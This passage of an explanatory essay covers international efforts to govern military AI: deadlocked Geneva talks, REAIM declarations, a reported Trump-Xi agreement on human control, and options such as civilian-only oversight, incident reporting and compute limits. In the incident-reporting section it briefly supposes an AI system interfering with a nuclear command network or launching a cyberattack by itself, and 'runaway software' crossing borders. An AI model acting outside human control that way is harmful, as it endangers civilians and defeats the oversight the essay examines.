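The expert group will now work on that text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

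JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on a mandate to American and Russian opposition. Løvold also names both countries, but says that the United States helped weaken the text earlier and Russia made the final refusals. He does not list China among the states that blocked the mandate. We can infer little from this about what China would accept, because a government that dislikes a treaty can stay quiet while another blocks it.

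Supporters could take the subject to the General Assembly or write their own treaty, as other groups of states did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No single state could veto such a treaty. However, the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties and would probably stay out of this one.

### Declarations without duties

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits to discuss military AI more broadly. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China supported a short call for responsible use. Nearly 100 countries took part in the second, in Seoul in September 2024, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The "Blueprint for Action" adopted there called for human control over all actions concerning nuclear weapons. China did not sign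 it, even though it was non-binding.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, Reuters reported. The United States and China did not sign.

The American-led Political Declaration of 2023 asks states to test military AI, give each system a well-defined use, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. An early version said that humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text left this out. Endorsing states promise to publish "appropriate information" about how they have carried out the declaration, and each state decides what is appropriate.

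| Process | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Launched it | Has not endorsed |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not sign |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Against | Did not oppose |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

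Until 2024 the United States supported voluntary principles that China avoided. By 2026 neither would sign even these.

### What China and the United States say they want

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 is mostly about civilian AI, but in one sentence it calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. China went further in a 2021 position paper, which asked states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and said that weapon systems must remain under human control.

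China has also said it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that have no human oversight after launch and that nobody can switch off, as Breaking Defense explains. An army has little use for a weapon it cannot stop, so China could accept such a ban and still build nearly every autonomous system it is likely to want.

The American position has an equally convenient gap, because a Pentagon directive, public since 2012, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each target. The current administration also objects to international bodies having authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence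 dialogue and incident channel*.

Both governments therefore endorse human control in general, but each keeps the power to decide what human control means. In the past three years, neither has accepted a duty that would require it to cancel a military AI project.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than in the larger forums. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House fact sheet did not define "incident".

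Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
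- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The three versions would have very different effects. The first might cover software that decides which intercepted messages an analyst sees. The third would require one person to be involved in launching an operation, but software could then choose every target. American forces would have met that requirement in the war with Iran, since people ordered the campaign, so it would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab.

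China's written account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's proposal and does not mention military decisions or any agreement about them. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained by the end of November how the agreement would work.

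An earlier, narrower agreement was better documented. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that humans should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. The White House put this in a statement, and China's official summary repeated the point, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. The agreement was not binding either, but each government could at least cite the other's account of it.

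Bessent may have described the Shenzhen conversation accurately. Leaders sometimes agree on things before officials write them down, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. But until one of the governments publishes a text, no one can say which of the three versions China accepted, if any.

### The case for leaving armies out

The difficulty of these talks supports the argument for keeping a new AI organisation civilian. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose one in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and certify each country whose regulator enforced them. Members would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling specialised chips to those countries. A country that broke the rules would lose trade without the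 need for a UN Security Council vote.

Agreement is easier to reach on civilian AI because defence ministries have less reason to object. Inspection is also less intrusive, since the organisation would mostly examine how national regulators supervise companies and would stay away from military bases and classified networks. The General Assembly adopted the civilian mandate of the UN's scientific panel on AI without a vote, which is some evidence that agreement is easier in this area.

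But a civilian remit doesn't guarantee agreement. In late November 2026, a General Assembly committee voted on a draft about the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. The draft passed by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The military AI resolution of 2025 had received more than twice as many votes in favour. The sponsors probably explain much of the difference. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Russia drafted the civilian text and that its co-authors included Belarus and North Korea.

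### The case against

The main objection to a civilian-only body is that it leaves out the uses of AI most likely to kill people. A country could win certification for its hospital software while its army fielded drones that choose their own targets. It could also avoid the rules by moving a project from a company to the defence ministry. A ban on imports would not affect a targeting system that the country builds and uses itself. Withholding chips might, because armies and companies want the same ones.

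A civilian remit also lets governments look restrained while giving up little. Russia removed the word "negotiate" from the autonomous weapons text on 21 November. Within days, its diplomats presented the UN draft, which left out military uses, as proof that Russia wanted AI to benefit everyone. China can point to WAICO in the same way, and the United States can point to principles it wrote for itself in 2023, but supporting any of these doesn't require a government to give up weapons.

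Civil aviation shows that a treaty can exclude military technology and still affect how states regulate it. The 1944 treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) excludes military aircraft, and ICAO has spent decades checking how well governments supervise their airlines. But the treaty also requires states to consider the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for military ones.

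In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The next year ICAO's members agreed on an amendment that bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine, killing 298 people. Almost eleven years later, in May 2025, ICAO's Council found that Russia had broken the rule, a finding Russia rejects.

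ICAO's rule gave a civilian organisation grounds to judge what armed forces had done to civilians, although it did not remove any missiles. An AI body could adopt a similar rule, with members promising to keep their military AI from damaging civilian networks in other countries. This would be easier to defend within a civilian remit than a limit on drones.

### Five changes that would give a clause force

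The table lists ways governments could strengthen WAICO's civilian clause, or a similar one, starting with those that would require the smallest concessions from the major powers.

| Change | Who would have to consent | What others could check |
|---|---|---|
| End-use conditions on shared models and compute | The Council, or each supplier | Use of hosted models and computing |
| Public declarations of military AI policy | Each government, for itself | Whether known purchases fit the policy |
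| Incident reporting | The governments that share a channel | Incidents with visible effects |
| Undertaking on specific uses | Every state it is to bind | Published orders, some evidence after attacks |
| Verified limits on AI development | The United States and China first | Large data centres and training runs |

*End-use conditions* would make WAICO's scope limit more like the IAEA's assistance condition. The Council could ban military use in every project contract without amending the founding agreement. Checking compliance is quite feasible for computing. If a university receives 10,000 chip-hours for medical research and its country's army secretly uses 700 of them to adapt a translation model, good logs might reveal that 7 per cent of the allowance is missing.

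The conditions would conflict with WAICO's open-source projects, because an open-source licence, as usually defined, cannot forbid any field of use. WAICO would have to choose between the two. The conditions would have little effect on the Chinese and Russian armies, which do not depend on WAICO. China might still reject them because they would make its technology less attractive to the governments it wants to recruit.

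*Public declarations* need no treaty. A government would publish which decisions it reserves for humans, how it tests military AI, and who answers for mistakes. Outsiders could compare these declarations with contract notices, as researchers have done with Chinese military purchases. The United States already publishes part of its policy, including a Pentagon directive, so its rivals have some idea of what to hold it to. China has no known equivalent of that directive.

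WAICO could not demand declarations about armies, but its members could make them at the UN. The low number of replies there suggests that smaller governments need help. The major powers might refuse because an enemy could learn from a precise policy when their forces have to wait for a human. Judging by the texts they have endorsed so far, they are more likely to publish something too vague to test.

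*Incident reporting* has already begun between the United States and China, at least on paper. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) explains why it matters. If one country's AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a cyberattack by itself, the other government might have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack. American and Chinese experts have proposed that both governments prepare for such cases.

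Telling another government that an incident was an accident helps only if that government takes the call and believes the explanation. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments may also refuse to report incidents because reporting means admitting failure and can expose how a secret system works. Almost nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon still had not released its findings.

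A civilian organisation could run part of such a system. The IAEA passes on warnings under a 1986 convention written within months of the Chernobyl disaster. The convention covers any nuclear reactor, wherever it is. States accepted this because radiation crosses borders regardless of who owns the reactor. Runaway software can also cross borders. WAICO could reasonably handle warnings about a military AI system that was disrupting hospitals abroad, though its members would first have to agree that handling them counts as civilian work.

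*A member undertaking on specific uses* is the first of the five changes that would directly limit what armies do. It could bar AI systems from launching nuclear weapons, or require a person to approve every target. WAICO's members would have to amend their agreement or add a protocol, and under general treaty law neither would bind a state that did not accept it. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* gives American and Chinese views on which national security uses of AI the two countries might accept, so at least some of the groundwork exists.

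The major powers would have different reasons to refuse each version. The one on nuclear launch should be the easiest for them to accept, since China and the United States already said much the same in Lima. A rule on every target would slow forces that plan to strike a thousand targets a day, and each side would suspect the other of ignoring it in battle. Russia refused to negotiate on prohibitions in Geneva. It could not veto an amendment that other WAICO members accepted for themselves, but that amendment would not constrain the Russian army.

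*Verified limits* would be the most burdensome option. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, published a draft treaty in November 2025 to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

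These limits are very strict, since the leading models of 2024 took more than ten times as much compute as the ban would allow. Because the limits depend on the amount of compute, a defence ministry could not escape them by calling its work defensive. But the army's translation model would still be allowed, because adapting it took 10²¹ FLOP on eight chips, which is below every threshold in the draft. The treaty would prevent both armies and companies from getting more powerful general-purpose models, but armies could still adapt the ones that already exist.

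Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. The United States would have to give up a technological lead that Bessent, in the same interview about Shenzhen, called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China would have to show foreigners where its chips are while the United States tightens the rules on selling it more. Each would have to trust that the other had no hidden data centres. Supporters can reply that both governments say they fear losing control of AI, and that this fear might eventually outweigh the wish to stay ahead.
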